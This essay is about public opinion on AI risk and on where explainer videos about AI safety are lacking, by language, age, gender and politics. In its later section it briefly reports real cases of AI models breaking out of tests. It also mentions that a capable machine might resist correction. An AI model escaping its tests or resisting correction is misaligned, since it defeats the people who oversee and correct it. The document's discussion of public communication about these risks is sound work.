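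People worry more about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents, by 52% to 33% in a Quinnipiac University poll. But they don't seem to have biological weapons in mind. According to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, people in Seismic's five countries expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and preventing pandemics. That is reasonable, since AI may well speed up work on vaccines, but it could also help an amateur make a pathogen. A video that covered both possibilities would tell many viewers something new.

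The public also seems ready to hear about concentrated power. Authoritarian control was one of the leading concerns in Travis M.'s survey, and Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In AI 2027's happier ending, a small group of executives and officials controls the safe AI. Video makers could start there, with humanity safe from AI, and ask who could then vote these people out.

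### Audiences with little made for them

The best-known explainers are in English. French speakers are relatively well served, with Le Futurologue and The Flares. In 2026 the public broadcaster ARTE, which publishes in seven languages, released *Warum haben KI-Entwickler Angst vor der Auslöschung der Menschheit?*, a five-minute explainer about why AI developers fear human extinction. It is available in German and French, but its page links to no version in Spanish, Polish, Italian or Romanian.

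When AI in Context launched in July 2025, a member of a Berlin AI safety group offered to help it make German versions, but thought Spanish, Hindi and perhaps Mandarin were more important. They pointed to Kurzgesagt, whose German and Spanish channels each had about two million subscribers, compared with 24 million for the English one. Spanish has roughly five times as many native speakers as German, so the Spanish channel has much more room to grow. Translating a good script for Kurzgesagt's existing Hindi channel would also be far easier than starting a new channel.

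Mandarin is harder, because mainland China blocks YouTube. A maker would have to use domestic platforms such as Bilibili or Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and accept official censorship. English-language accounts of the field barely mention these platforms, so there may be more explainers on them than outsiders realise. Huxiu's article about who makes people anxious about AI shows that the American dispute reaches Chinese readers, though partly as a story about lobbyists and paid influencers. Scripts written for worried Americans would probably need a different opening in China, which seems much more optimistic about AI.

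Surveys also have a language gap. Nearly all the good ones are American, and Seismic's covered only rich countries and Poland. Opinion varies even within Europe. Futurion (2026) found that Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in Seismic's five countries, and were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. Video makers know much less about what people in Mexico, Nigeria or India believe, so they would have to guess which misunderstandings to correct.

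Women were more pessimistic than men in the Swedish survey, and women and poorer people were more worried than average in Seismic's. Doom Debates' audience is almost entirely male. The QAVM method gives more weight to rich or influential viewers, so a funder who applied it strictly would pay less to reach some of the people who worry most. Janet Oganah's TikTok videos about AI and work are a rare exception.

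Knowledge differs by age and education too. In Searchlight's data, older people were more likely to think programmers write the rules, while graduates and the youngest adults were more likely to know that chatbots learn from text. White-collar workers also did better than blue-collar and service workers on a question about chatbots making things up. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults are increasingly concerned and fear for their jobs. A video for them could start with work, while one for older people might first need to explain what training is.

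About half of American adults don't use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. An explainer that begins with ChatGPT does little for them, and television, radio or a local newspaper may reach them more easily than another YouTube channel.

### More awareness or better explanations

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". Wilson argues for closing it because governments acted on past dangers when the public demanded it, and because only public pressure can win safety researchers the time they need. The Existential Risk Observatory gives this some support, reporting that people who were aware of the risk often favoured strong measures such as a government-ordered pause. However, it doubts that a majority would yet support regulation aimed specifically at extinction. One reader of its post thought the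 work of raising awareness was nearly finished, since a quarter of Americans named AI unprompted.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also calls for a broad campaign, but not one about extinction. It cites search data: searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news stories in August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides. People searched when they could picture a victim. The paper accepts that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion, but attributes this to viewers already knowing what had happened to Hiroshima. AI has no comparable event, but by August 2026 there were real cases of models breaking out of tests, and Engagious found that one of these made catastrophe seem plausible to both liberals and conservatives. The paper's case against talking about extinction is probably weaker now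 than when Seismic tested its messages.

The best argument for deeper explanation is that opinion without much knowledge can change quickly. Rutgers University found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, while the overall figure had barely changed. Many people had apparently changed their minds along with their party. If worry about extinction works the same way, campaigners could lose half their supporters when the presidency changes parties. Someone who understands why a capable machine might resist correction has a reason to worry that doesn't depend on party loyalty, though party loyalty can still influence them.

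Deeper explanation takes viewers more time and won't necessarily make AI a priority for voters. The people who choose a 40-minute video on alignment are often those who need it least. YouGov's 2024 poll found more concern about extinction among people who said they knew a great deal about AI (49%) than among the public as a whole (36%). But the Rutgers results show that people's claims about their own knowledge are a poor guide to what they know, and people may have read about AI because they were already worried.

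For American audiences, videos that explain the risk now seem more useful than videos that only announce it. Most Americans have already heard or fear that AI might kill everyone, but few could say why it might happen. In languages with hardly any explainers, a simple introduction could still be the most useful video to make. Explanations can also be short. A one-minute clip could correct the belief, still held by about a third of Americans in 2025, that people write a chatbot's rules line by line.
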